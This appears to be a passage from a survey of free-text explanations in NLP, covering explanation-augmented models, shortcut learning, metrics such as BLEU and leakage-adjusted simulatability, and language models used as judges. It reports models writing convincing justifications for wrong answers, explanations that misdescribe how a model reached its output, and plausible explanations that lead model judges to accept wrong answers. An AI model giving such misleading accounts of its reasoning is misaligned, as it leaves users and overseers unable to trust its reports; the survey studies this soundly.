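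Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, compared four designs built from the same T5 model. In two of them, the explanation was added to the input, as in CAGE. In the other two, it was only an additional training target. Within each pair, one design wrote explanations from the original input alone and the other wrote them for a given label. None of the four differed significantly in accuracy from a T5 model without explanations, on either SNLI or three-choice CommonsenseQA.

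Their version of CAGE scored 66.74% on the development questions, against 68.84% for T5 alone. When they rebuilt it with GPT-2 and BERT, which is closer to the original, it scored 63.16%, against 67.89% for BERT alone. That loss of almost five points is rather large to be chance on 950 questions, and Rajani and colleagues had reported a gain on the same questions, so the original improvement looks fragile.

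The null result rules out less on CommonsenseQA than on SNLI. On CommonsenseQA, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a real gain of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. On SNLI, the margins are well under one point, and the models trained on the full dataset improved by at most 0.2 points.

Hase and colleagues' self-rationalizing models did not show the drop in accuracy that Wiegreffe and colleagues measured on the same three-choice questions. Differences in set-up could explain this. Hase and colleagues had the model produce the label and the explanation in separate passes, and took the listed answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues' model wrote the answer and explanation as one string and could put any words where the answer belonged. Some of the reported drop may come from that format rather than from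 explaining.

### Models that come to depend on explanations

Human explanations make a model much more accurate if it also receives them at test time. Rajani and colleagues gave a BERT model CoS-E explanations in both training and testing, and it reached 89.8% accuracy. They called this setting unfair because the people who wrote the explanations had seen the answers.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, tried to distinguish explanations that really help from those that only give away the answer. They sorted the explanations for 1,221 five-choice questions by whether they revealed the answer and whether they added background knowledge. Only 59 explanations added knowledge without revealing the answer, such as "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" for a question about what would not be true of a punctured basketball.

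In their main result, using just 5% of the CoS-E explanations in training improved performance by 47.22%. This is a relative gain on those 59 questions, where accuracy rose from 40.68% to 59.89%, or about eleven more correct answers. The starting point is also artificially low, because it comes from a T5 model that had never seen an explanation in training but received one with each test question, and the unfamiliar text lowered its accuracy. Over all 1,221 questions, this model scored 57.00% without explanations and 46.11% with them, so some of the improvement must come from learning the format.

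QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how quantities relate, gives a cleaner result. One question might ask whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks. Each question comes with a general fact that helps to answer it but does not reveal the answer. T5 scored 70.88% without the facts and 81.51% with them for every training and test question. With facts for 30% of the training questions, it scored 71.51%. So good explanations contain information that a model can use, but T5 needed many of them in training, and someone had to supply one for each test question.

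Models also learn shortcuts from explanations, such as relying on the order of the sentences. In ECQA, the reason for the correct answer always comes before the reasons against the others. Sun and colleagues trained T5 with 5% of these explanations in their original order, and it scored 93.94%. Its score fell to 76.66% when they shuffled the sentences of the test explanations.

In ordinary use, nobody explains the right answer to a model in advance, and a model trained with such explanations can then do worse than one trained without them. On questions without explanations, Sun and colleagues' T5 model scored 57.00% when trained without explanations, 48.24% after training with all the CoS-E explanations, and 38.08% after training with all the ECQA ones. Models trained and tested with T5's imitations of the human explanations also did worse than the model trained without any, scoring 43.90%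 for CoS-E and 44.64% for ECQA.

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, tested what happens when generated explanations replace human ones. They used the CAGE design, with GPT-2 writing the explanations and BERT as the classifier. On ECQA, a classifier trained and tested on human explanations was right 94.5% of the time. When the same classifier received GPT-2's explanations instead, its accuracy fell to 25.3% or 23.1%, depending on which of two GPT-2 models wrote them, while guessing would give 20%. Accuracy fell because BERT had learned to rely on the explanations, and GPT-2's were often unreliable.

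Further training on generated explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy, raising it to about 46%. Kunz and colleagues' classifier scored 33.8% without explanations, but this is a weak baseline. Their classifier classified each answer option separately, and Rajani and colleagues' BERT had scored 56.7% on five-choice questions without explanations. On e-SNLI the drop was smaller, but the classifier was still more accurate without explanations (89.8%) than with generated ones, which gave about 84% before the further training and about 86% after it.

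### Explanations and shortcuts

Human explanations describe reasons, so learning to write them might make a model rely less on shortcuts such as the link between "sleeping" and contradiction. Overall accuracy could miss this benefit. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested for it with six models of 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model with and without explanations, on 1,000 to 100,000 inference examples and also on commonsense questions. In some of their test examples, the shortcuts in the training data lead to a wrong answer.

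Explanations tended to help when training data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. On the hard SNLI examples, the medium-sized GPT-2 model gained 3.6 points from explanations with 1,000 training examples and lost 1.4 points with 50,000. Results also varied by model. T5-Base, which Wiegreffe, Hase and Sun each used with their colleagues, lost 1.7 to 3.5 points at every training size of 2,500 examples or more. Within a family of models, larger ones benefited more.

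Ross and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a model trained to explain itself is more trustworthy for that reason.

### Explanations in prompts

With newer language models, people often skip training and instead put a few worked examples in the prompt, which can include human explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested this on four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mistral-7B. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had got wrong when it tried them without help.

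Human explanations were available for two of the six tasks and made almost no difference to accuracy on either. On ECQA, average accuracy was 79.1% with examples alone and 77.3% with human explanations added. On e-SNLI, it went from 72.4% to 72.6%. Accuracy was about the same with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, at 79.9% on ECQA and 70.1% on e-SNLI.

The large gains came on tasks that had no human explanations. With explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 81.4% at spotting sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% at evaluating logical expressions. Much of the gain may come from getting the model to write out its reasoning, because accuracy was already 75.2% and 80.6% when the model was told to think step by step and given no examples.

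Dhaini and colleagues also paired each example with an explanation written for a different one. On ECQA, swapping the human explanations this way changed nothing, which suggests that the models hardly used their content. On e-SNLI, it lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, so the models did use those explanations, even though the right ones had added little to what the models learned from the labels.

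## Which tasks suit free-text explanations?

A task needs free text when the reason for a label depends on knowledge that the input doesn't state. When the input contains the evidence, highlighting it may be enough. Wiegreffe and colleagues make roughly this distinction between reasoning tasks, such as commonsense questions and natural language inference, and tasks that involve finding information in a document.

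Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a review, labeled negative, that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer won't waste any more words on it. Someone who saw only those two words would choose the same label, and a sentence explaining that "horrendous" is negative would tell an English speaker nothing new.

Highlights have limits even for reviews. Many reviews contain both praise and criticism, and the label depends on which outweighs the other. Tan points out that researchers usually ask annotators to mark only the words that support the label, so the highlight for a mixed review leaves out the other side. A free-text explanation such as "The acting is good, but the reviewer was bored throughout" would show both sides and which one mattered more.

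Commonsense questions can depend on knowledge they don't state. One asks where a man who wants air conditioning while he watches Saturday's game would probably install it. The answer is "house", but the words in the question support this only if the reader knows that people often watch games at home. Free text can supply that knowledge, but unlike a highlight, which can only mark the wrong words, it can also make a false claim about the world. The T5 model that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained on human explanations answered this question correctly but explained that "a house is the only place that would have air conditioning."

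### When the reason is something missing

A highlight can't mark what the input lacks, as the neutral pair about the child in the swing showed. In another neutral e-SNLI pair, the premise mentions a shirtless man wearing white shorts, and the hypothesis is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The pair is neutral only because the premise doesn't mention what the man is doing. The highlight includes "running on the sidewalk", but those words could also appear in a pair with another label. The label would be entailment if the premise described a man jogging along a sidewalk in white shorts, and contradiction if it described him asleep in bed.

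Harmless comments raise the same problem. For a dataset of 1,089 online comments, students highlighted the parts they considered personal attacks, but a harmless comment has no such part. Carton and colleagues studied whether human highlights contain enough information to predict the label, and the most worrying results were for neutral e-SNLI pairs and harmless comments. Wiegreffe and Marasović, who cite this study, advise researchers to check whether highlighting can explain a label at all before using highlights for it.

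Free text only partly solves the problem of explaining why a comment is harmless. "The comment contains no insult" is a correct explanation for every harmless comment, so it does little more than restate the label. A better explanation would address whatever might look like an attack, for example by noting that the writer calls an argument stupid but not the person who made it. Even then, a reader would have to read the whole comment to confirm that it contains no attack.

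### Do explanations make sense without the input?

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether human free-text explanations, like good highlights, are sufficient on their own to indicate the label. They trained one T5 model to predict the label from the explanation alone and another to predict it from the explanation and the input. For commonsense questions, both models also saw the answer choices. The table compares the two models' accuracy with that of a T5 model that received no explanation.

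| Dataset | Input alone | Explanation alone | Both | Gain from adding the input to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 97.67% | 98.72% | 1.05 points |
| CoS-E v1.0, three choices | 69.16% | 84.84% | 90.42% | 5.58 points |
| CoS-E v1.11, five choices | 61.75% | 68.63% | 80.84% | 12.21 points |

For e-SNLI, adding the sentence pair to the explanation raises label-prediction accuracy by only about one point, probably because annotators had to write explanations that make sense on their own. Some explanations still need the pair, such as Wiegreffe and colleagues' example "A woman is not a person", which could accompany either a contradiction or an entailment. The 97.67% accuracy from explanations alone also doesn't prove that they contain complete reasons, since their wording often follows patterns that give the label away.

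Annotators for CoS-E had no such rule, and many of their explanations make sense only alongside the question. In version 1.0, adding the question gave a net gain of about 53 correct answers out of 950.

The gain is larger for version 1.11 partly because that version's data is poor. Its explanations average about 7 tokens, compared with 13 in version 1.0, and roughly 11% of them are repeated junk phrases. A model given only a junk phrase has to guess among five choices. A model that also sees the question can ignore the phrase, and T5 answers correctly about 62% of the time without an explanation. By this rough calculation, junk phrases account for four or five of the 12 points.

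The table also shows that adding the explanations to the input raises accuracy by about 8 points on e-SNLI, 21 on CoS-E v1.0 and 19 on v1.11. This fits the idea that free text is most useful where the input leaves out the most information. The support is weak, though, because accuracy on e-SNLI could rise by only nine points and many CoS-E explanations contain the answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't expect free-text explanations to be sufficient on reasoning tasks, which helps explain why pipelines do badly on CoS-E.

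### Labels that people can't explain

Free-text explanations also require a writer who knows the reason for the label, and Tan argues that for some tasks there may be no such person.

Tan distinguishes tasks by where their labels come from. In emulation tasks, such as natural language inference, people supply the labels and a model learns to reproduce their judgements. In discovery tasks, the labels come from events in the world, such as how popular a tweet became or whether a medical treatment worked, and a model may find patterns that people haven't noticed. People who can't predict these labels have little basis for explaining them.

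Even people who can predict a label may be unable to explain it. Tan, drawing on work by the philosopher Robert Wilson and the psychologist Frank Keil, gives the example of a car. Most people can predict that it will start when they turn the ignition switch, but few can explain in detail why. Similarly, people know that they shouldn't slap a stranger, but a full explanation might require a theory of morality. Tan concedes that researchers may not want such deep explanations. That objection is reasonable for commonsense questions, where an explanation only has to satisfy a reader who already shares most of the writer's knowledge, but it doesn't hold for discovery tasks.

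People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Tan cites research on admission decisions, where people can use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. An annotator who explains such a decision may leave out its cause without meaning to mislead.

Wiegreffe and Marasović name two tasks that people might struggle to explain even after intensive training: detecting deception and predicting recidivism (whether an offender will commit another crime). Both are discovery tasks in Tan's sense. An annotator who is told that a defendant reoffended might write that the defendant had two earlier convictions, although some people with two convictions never reoffend. If told that the same defendant hadn't reoffended, the annotator might instead cite his steady job. A model trained on these explanations would learn to write convincing explanations for outcomes that the annotators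 couldn't have predicted.

Before collecting explanations, researchers could test how often people choose the right label without being shown it. If people do little better than chance, their explanations are poor training data, even if they sound sensible.

Medicine includes both kinds of task. Whether a drug works is a matter of discovery, but whether a published trial reports that it worked is a question about a text. For the Evidence Inference dataset, experts answered questions about what trials reported and marked the supporting passage in each article. A highlight suits this task if the reader is also an expert, but a patient may not understand a line of statistics without a sentence explaining it. So the choice between a highlight and free text depends on the reader as well as the task.

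Some reasons are hard to put into words, even for people who know them. Jansen and colleagues wrote explanations for elementary science questions, but dropped about 18% of the questions because they involved knowledge, such as spatial or mathematical knowledge, that was difficult to describe simply.

### Images

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, had a similar difficulty with questions about photographs. It is hard to explain why a banana in a picture is yellow, beyond saying that it looks yellow. They therefore chose questions that, according to earlier ratings, only someone aged nine or older could answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. The resulting dataset, VQA-X, has about 42,000 explanations for 28,180 images.

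An explanation of an image has to be both true of the image and relevant to the answer. Park and colleagues' second dataset, ACT-X, contains photographs of 397 activities, including road biking and mountain biking. Both involve a bicycle and a helmet, so an explanation has to mention the road or the mountain path to justify the label.

Park and colleagues trained the same model on human explanations and on ordinary image descriptions, which can be accurate without explaining a decision. On VQA-X, judges rated 45.1% of the model's texts at least as good as human explanations when it had trained on explanations, and 34.5% when it had trained on descriptions. On ACT-X, the figures were 38.2% and 22.9%.

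The paired photographs help to show whether an explanation matches the picture. When asked whether the water was calm, the model answered no for one photograph, citing waves and foam, and yes for the other, citing the absence of waves and the reflection of the sun. A model that always gave the usual reason for this kind of question would have been wrong about one of them. But the model also generated justifications for wrong answers. In one case, it mislabelled an activity as vacuuming, focused on an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner, and justified the label.

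The model could also mark parts of the image, which sometimes worked better than text. When the question was whether a surfer was leaning forward, its text explanation was "because he is riding a wave", which is true but doesn't explain the answer. The marked region made his posture clear. Text worked better when the question was whether the sky was cloudy, because marking patches of blue sky doesn't show that there are no clouds elsewhere. Similarly, highlighting words in a comment can't show that it contains no insults.

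### Driving

Explanations of driving have to connect something visible, such as a red light, to an action and often to a traffic rule. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for more than 26,000 actions in 77 hours of dashcam video. Crowdworkers who knew US driving rules imagined they were driving instructors and entered what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. For example, a worker might enter a change to the left lane in one box and a school bus stopping ahead in the other.

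These workers were explaining the actions of drivers whose thoughts they couldn't know. Kim and colleagues then trained a model to write similar explanations for a neural network that controlled a vehicle's acceleration and course. The human explanations were therefore two steps removed from the network's reasons, since they came from observers and concerned human drivers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations and that obtaining a true record of the network's reasons was impossible. They still considered the explanations useful because a visible traffic sign or stopped car usually makes the likely reason clear.

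To connect its text more closely to the network, the explainer was trained to focus on the same parts of the image as the network did. Judges rated 66.0% of this version's explanations as correct, compared with 93.5% of its descriptions of what the car was doing. Without this training, 64.0% of the explanations were correct. With only 250 video segments in the test, the two-point difference could easily be chance, but the gap between descriptions and explanations is too large for that. Even when both models focus on the same car, the explanation may be wrong about how that car affected the decision.

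More recent systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these models on 20,498 driving questions. The models received clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage, or no image at all. Without an image, they often gave plausible answers and scored about as well as with clean images. This is partly because driving datasets make guessing easy. In the dataset the researchers started from, "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about what the vehicle would do next, so they rebalanced the answers for their own test. The models also acknowledged image damage only when asked about it directly.

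*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) found similar problems in six open-source models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The best model answered 78.3% of the bad-weather questions correctly. But the models made confident decisions even when given a blank image, and their answers changed too little when the researchers added fog, rain or snow to a clear scene. These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may do better.

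Such tests help judge explanations as well as answers. If a model would recommend headlights even with a blank image, it didn't need the rain in the picture to reach that decision, though "because it is raining" may still be a good justification.

The table summarises what an explanation has to supply for each type of task.

| Type of task | What the explanation must supply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
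| Film reviews | The decisive words; a highlight is often enough | It hides evidence for the other label |
| Commonsense questions | Knowledge that the question leaves out | The supposed knowledge is false |
| Neutral pairs and harmless posts | What is missing from the text | One stock sentence fits every case |
| Questions about images | Visible details that bear on the answer | The details are irrelevant or not in the image |
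| Driving | The visible cause of an action, and any relevant traffic rule | The model would have decided the same without the image |
| Findings in medical trial reports | The relevant passage, with an explanation for non-experts | The reader can't interpret the passage |
| Deception and recidivism | A cause that people may not know | The explanation is a story invented to fit the outcome |

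## How are explanations scored, and what does each score miss?

Researchers score free-text explanations mainly by comparing them with human ones, asking people to rate them, or testing whether they help an observer predict the model's output. Language models now often stand in for the raters and observers. None of these methods examines the computation behind a prediction, so each can give a high score to an explanation that misdescribes how the model made its prediction.

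### Similarity to a human explanation

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a generated text also appear in a human reference text. It lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the reference. An exact copy of the reference scores 100.

Suppose the reference is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The explanation "Nobody has a race track at home" gives much the same reason but would score close to zero, while "A race track is usually in someone's yard" would score well despite stating the opposite.

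BERTScore penalizes differences in wording less. The language model BERT turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore pairs each token in the explanation or the reference with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities, so "garden" can match "yard". But a good explanation can still score badly if it gives a different reason from the reference.

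For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues scored their predict-then-explain model's explanations against two human explanations of each sentence pair, then scored a third human explanation against the same two. The model scored 22.40, almost the same as the human score of 22.51, although only about a third of its explanations were correct. Their attention model scored 27.58, well above the human score, probably because models learn typical phrasing, which overlaps with other people's sentences more than any one person's phrasing does.

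Camburu and colleagues judged BLEU unreliable for this task. It still ranked their three explainers in the same order as the hand grading did, so it may distinguish between similar models.

Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, ran a much larger test on tasks that combine images and text. They collected human ratings of 3,566 explanations from four models and checked how well ten automatic scores correlated with them. BERTScore did best, with a rank correlation of 0.293, where 1 means it ordered the explanations exactly as people did and 0 means no relation. The usual four-word version of BLEU reached 0.216.

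The results also depended on the dataset. BERTScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.431 on VQA-X but 0.138 on Visual Commonsense Reasoning, where BLEU had no significant correlation. Kayser and colleagues suggest that explanations in the second dataset are more speculative, so there are more good ways to explain the same answer. For example, a girl may be happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or "because her team just scored a goal", and either explanation could be right even though they share almost no content.

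Ratings from a few people are noisy, which lowers every correlation, so the automatic scores may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. Automatic scores are also cheap, and Kayser and colleagues used a mix of them to choose their models' settings because human ratings would have cost too much.

The human reference explains the gold label, even when the model predicts a different one, and a better measure of similarity would not fix this. Hase and colleagues describe a case where the correct answer is A and the model predicts B. An explanation that supports A will score higher than one that supports B, because it will resemble the human reference more closely.

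### What raters see

Human ratings need no reference text, but they depend on what the raters have to judge. Kayser and colleagues' raters first answered the task question themselves, and the researchers discarded their ratings if they got it wrong. The raters then judged whether an explanation justified the answer, choosing yes (scored 1), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) or no (0). Each rater judged the human explanation and the model's explanation for the same item without knowing which was which, so that everyone had a similar standard of comparison.

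Raters could also report that an explanation failed to justify the answer, made no sense, or misdescribed the image, for example by mentioning a person on a surfboard when the picture shows a dog on one.

These raters saw only explanations of correct answers. In the benchmark's overall score, an explanation of a wrong answer counts as zero. This is reasonable for scoring arguments, but it leaves out the cases where a user most needs to know why the model chose its answer.

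Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. The workers rated from 1 to 5 whether an explanation "tells me why they picked their answer", judging how well it supported the answer rather than whether it was true. In one example from the instructions, someone had answered "friend's house" to a question about having fun with no one around. The instructions gave "friend's house is where you can have fun by yourself" as a good explanation, because a person who believed it would choose that answer. They also described all the answers and explanations as other people's, although four of the five in each set came from models.

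The raters in both studies could not see how a model reached its answer, so they would have had good reason to give the violinist explanation the highest score.

Trust ratings don't show whether an explanation describes the model. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people whether explanations were trustworthy and could be relied on. The raters had only the sentence pair and the explanation, so they could judge only whether the text seemed reliable.

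An explanation can also change what raters think of the answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models made people rate implausible wrong answers as more plausible. But arguments for very plausible correct answers lowered those answers' ratings.

### Simulatability

Simulatability measures how well an observer can predict a model's output. To score explanations, researchers compare the observer's predictions with and without them. The observer can be a person or another model. Wiegreffe and colleagues define the score as a difference in accuracy:

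simulatability score = Acc(ŷ | x, e) − Acc(ŷ | x)

Here x is the input, e is the explanation, and ŷ is the model's output, whether right or wrong. If an observer predicts 70% of the outputs from the inputs alone and 80% with the explanations added, the score is 10 points.

Some researchers have the observer predict the gold label instead of the model's output. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this because they added heavy noise to their models, which made many outputs too garbled to predict. Sun and colleagues used the same variant, and T5's imitations of human explanations scored about −13 points for CoS-E and −12 for ECQA. This variant measures how useful an explanation is for the task, but not whether it helps an observer predict the model's mistakes.

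An explanation can score well by giving away the label, even when the score measures how well an observer predicts the model's own output. Researchers call this label leakage. For example, an observer who reads "The answer is contradiction" will predict the output perfectly without learning the reason for it.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to account for two ways an observer can succeed without using an explanation's reasoning. First, the input alone may make the output obvious, so they subtract the observer's accuracy without the explanation, as in the formula above. The second is leakage, which they handle by dividing the cases into two groups.

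Let c(·) be 1 if the observer predicts the model's output correctly from the information in the brackets, and 0 if not. Case i is leaking if c(eᵢ) = 1, meaning that the observer gets the output right from the explanation alone. The gain from the explanation is c(xᵢ, eᵢ) − c(xᵢ). It is 1 if the explanation corrects a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 if it makes no difference. LAS averages the gain within each group and then averages the two results:

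LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ [c(xᵢ, eᵢ) − c(xᵢ)], summed over the n₁ leaking cases

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ [c(xᵢ, eᵢ) − c(xᵢ)], summed over the n₀ non-leaking cases

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Take ten cases, eight of them leaking:

| Group | Cases | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 8 | 6 | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 2 | −50 points |
| All | 10 | 9 | 8 | +10 points |

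The raw gain of 10 points suggests that the explanations help a little. LAS is (25 − 50) / 2 = −12.5 points, because one of the two explanations that did not reveal the output misled the observer. Those two cases count as much as the other eight together, so the score is sensitive to individual answers when a group is small. If the observer had got one more of those two right, LAS would have been +12.5 points.

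Hase and colleagues used a T5 model as the observer so they could score thousands of explanations. They trained it to predict the outputs of the model under test. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so the same observer could later predict from either one or both.

### What LAS showed

They scored human explanations and those from the four T5 designs whose accuracy they had compared. For human explanations, the observer had to predict the human label. The table gives LAS in points, with 95% margins of error.

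| Explanations | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| Extra training target, written from the input alone | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| Extra training target, written for the predicted label | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Added to the input, written from the input alone (as in CAGE) | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| Added to the input, one written for each possible label | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

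In the last design, the model writes an explanation for every possible answer before choosing an answer. Its explanations scored close to human ones on both datasets. Hase and colleagues warn that the similar scores show only a similar effect on the observer, not that the explanations are as good as human ones in every respect.

Within each pair of designs, explanations written for a particular label scored higher than those written from the input alone. A model that writes without a label can write an explanation that supports a different answer from the one it predicts. In the lowest-scoring design, the explanations that didn't leak the label tended to mislead the observer.

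BLEU and observer accuracy can differ sharply from LAS. On SNLI, all four designs had BLEU scores between 19.41 and 20.94, while their LAS differed by more than 22 points. On CommonsenseQA, the observer was right 92.31% of the time with explanations from the design in the third row, and 90.11% of the time with human explanations. That design's LAS was slightly negative, so much of the observer's success came from leakage or from inputs that were easy anyway.

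The scores vary more than their margins suggest. When Hase and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting points, the score of −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66. When they used the language model RoBERTa as the observer on SNLI, the score for human explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with a margin of 2.69, so it is uncertain whether human explanations help on SNLI at all by this measure. On CommonsenseQA, the score for human explanations stayed between 14.73 and 16.16 across three training runs.

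### Do people agree with LAS?

Three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 cases. For each case, one saw the input, another saw the explanation and the third saw both. They agreed with T5 about whether the explanation leaked in 468 of the 600 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53. In most of the other cases, a person could guess the output from the explanation and T5 could not.

Agreement about the gain was weaker, with a correlation of 0.29. Explanations helped T5 in 159 of the cases, but helped the human observers in only 50 of those. In another 104, the explanations made no difference to the observers, often because they could already predict the output from the input. These results support using T5 as a rough substitute for people when researchers average over many cases, but not to judge a single explanation. T5 was also trained on the model's past outputs, while the human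 observers were not.

The crowdworkers rated 200 examples from each dataset, and their ratings had little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was leakage, meaning that T5 could guess the output from the explanation alone. In a regression that also included T5's other predictions, leakage was associated with ratings 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 points higher on SNLI, on the five-point scale.

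That effect is small, and it may not be a bias. The workers judged how well an explanation supported the chosen answer, and a clear argument for an answer usually reveals what the answer is. Their instructions also told them to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. Still, a model could probably raise its ratings a little by making its answer more obvious, without improving its reasons.

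### Objections to simulatability

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the label. "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" leaks the label because it states a conflict, which also makes it a good explanation. e-SNLI required explanations to make sense on their own, which made leakage almost a requirement.

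LAS doesn't subtract points for leaking, but it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, so the few explanations that don't leak have a lot of influence. With 97% of human explanations leaking, about 300 of the 9,824 SNLI test cases determine half the score. Many of those explanations may be bad or oddly worded. If every explanation leaks, n₀ is zero and the formula gives no result.

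LAS₁, the other half of the score, would give about the same credit to a crude statement of the label as to a careful argument for it on the same inputs. When an explanation alone is enough for the observer to predict the label, the observer will nearly always be right with the explanation and the input together, so LAS₁ depends mainly on how often the observer fails with the input alone.

The score also depends on what the observer already knows. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested this by using the model's predicted label as its own explanation. This explanation is perfectly consistent with the label, so it should score very highly on simulatability without a leakage adjustment. It raised the accuracy of a pretrained T5 observer, similar to Hase and colleagues', by only 9.10 points on e-SNLI, presumably because the observer could already predict most outputs from the input.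 An observer with no pretraining gained 54.77 points.

They found a similar pattern with five people and 50 commonsense questions. They replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp") to keep people from using their knowledge of language. Showing the label raised accuracy by 71.60 points on the coded questions and 51.60 on the ordinary ones.

An observer without pretraining isolates what the explanation adds, but it poorly represents a reader who knows English. It is also less likely to reason like the model it is predicting, and using simulatability to judge faithfulness assumes that the two reason alike. Chan and colleagues concluded that researchers need to move beyond this kind of score, because a bare label maximises it but reveals very little about anyone's reasoning.

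An explanation can also help an observer predict the model's output while being false about the model. The violinist explanation does this, and it gets full credit because it leads the observer to predict "contradiction", as the model did. To catch the error, the observer would have to predict the model's answer to a changed input, such as one where the violinist is in bed.

### Language models as judges

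Many researchers now use language models instead of human raters to score explanations. The evidence that this works is strongest for narrow questions. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three models answered a yes-or-no question about each of 60 explanations of how a piece of context should affect a forecast. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of human raters 91.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 93.3% of the time.

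*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared how models and 12 people rated explanations of software failures. The models and people agreed closely on criteria about the cause of the failure and what to do about it, but less on brevity. The people also disagreed among themselves about brevity, so there was no clear standard for a model to match. The study used only 24 explanations, so its findings are tentative.

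Length can influence ratings from both people and models. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations of recommendations tended to get higher ratings from people (correlation 0.458) and from models (0.506). Longer explanations may contain more useful detail, but if people and models both prefer length, their agreement doesn't show that either is judging the content well.

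In the study closest to this field's tasks, however, none of the model judges' ratings correlated significantly with human ratings. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B rate explanations of e-SNLI pairs that their 48 human raters had also judged. The explanations came from three sizes of Qwen2.5, each in its original form and in three compressed versions.

This is weak evidence that the judges failed, because the comparison had only 12 averages, one for each version of each model. The highest correlation was 0.507, which isn't small, but with 12 points it would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The differences in quality between the versions were also subtle. There is stronger evidence that the judges rated more generously than people did. On a five-point scale for trustworthiness, DeepSeek-R1's average rating was about 4.9, while the human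 average was about 3.1.

An explanation can also distort a model's judgement of the answer it accompanies. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that take images and text as input. The models were given an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with an ordinary justification.

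With explanations, the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The explanations mostly made them more willing to accept any answer, without making them clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, which does not reflect most of the change. Generic text without a reason made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and explanations taken from other questions made them much more likely to do so. The greater willingness to accept answers therefore depended on text that supported the particular answer.

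The effect varied by judge. When shown explanations, open-source judges became about 20 points less likely to reject wrong answers, while two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more likely to reject them. The effect also appeared on easy questions. On a set that the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own, deliberately persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

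## Can a model learn to explain from a few dozen examples?

WT5 learned to explain natural language inference from more than half a million human-written explanations. Few tasks have nearly that many, and explanations are expensive to collect. If a model could learn from a few dozen examples, researchers could write the explanations for a new task themselves.

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) tested whether self-rationalizing models, which generate explanations along with their answers, can learn from a few examples in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*. They put together the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB) and had people rate the explanations from 0 to 100. The best model's explanations averaged about 51, and human explanations averaged 76.

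### The FEB benchmark

The researchers kept to tasks that they expected to be fairly easy to explain, with a fixed set of labels and human explanations of no more than three simple sentences. They left out CoS-E because it was too noisy. FEB has four tasks:

- **e-SNLI:** decide how a hypothesis relates to a premise.
- **ECQA:** answer a commonsense question with five choices. FEB uses only the reasons for the right answer, not those against the others.
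- **ComVE:** pick the less sensible of two sentences, such as "I drove my car to the gas station" and "I drove my computer to the gas station".
- **SBIC:** decide whether an online post is offensive.

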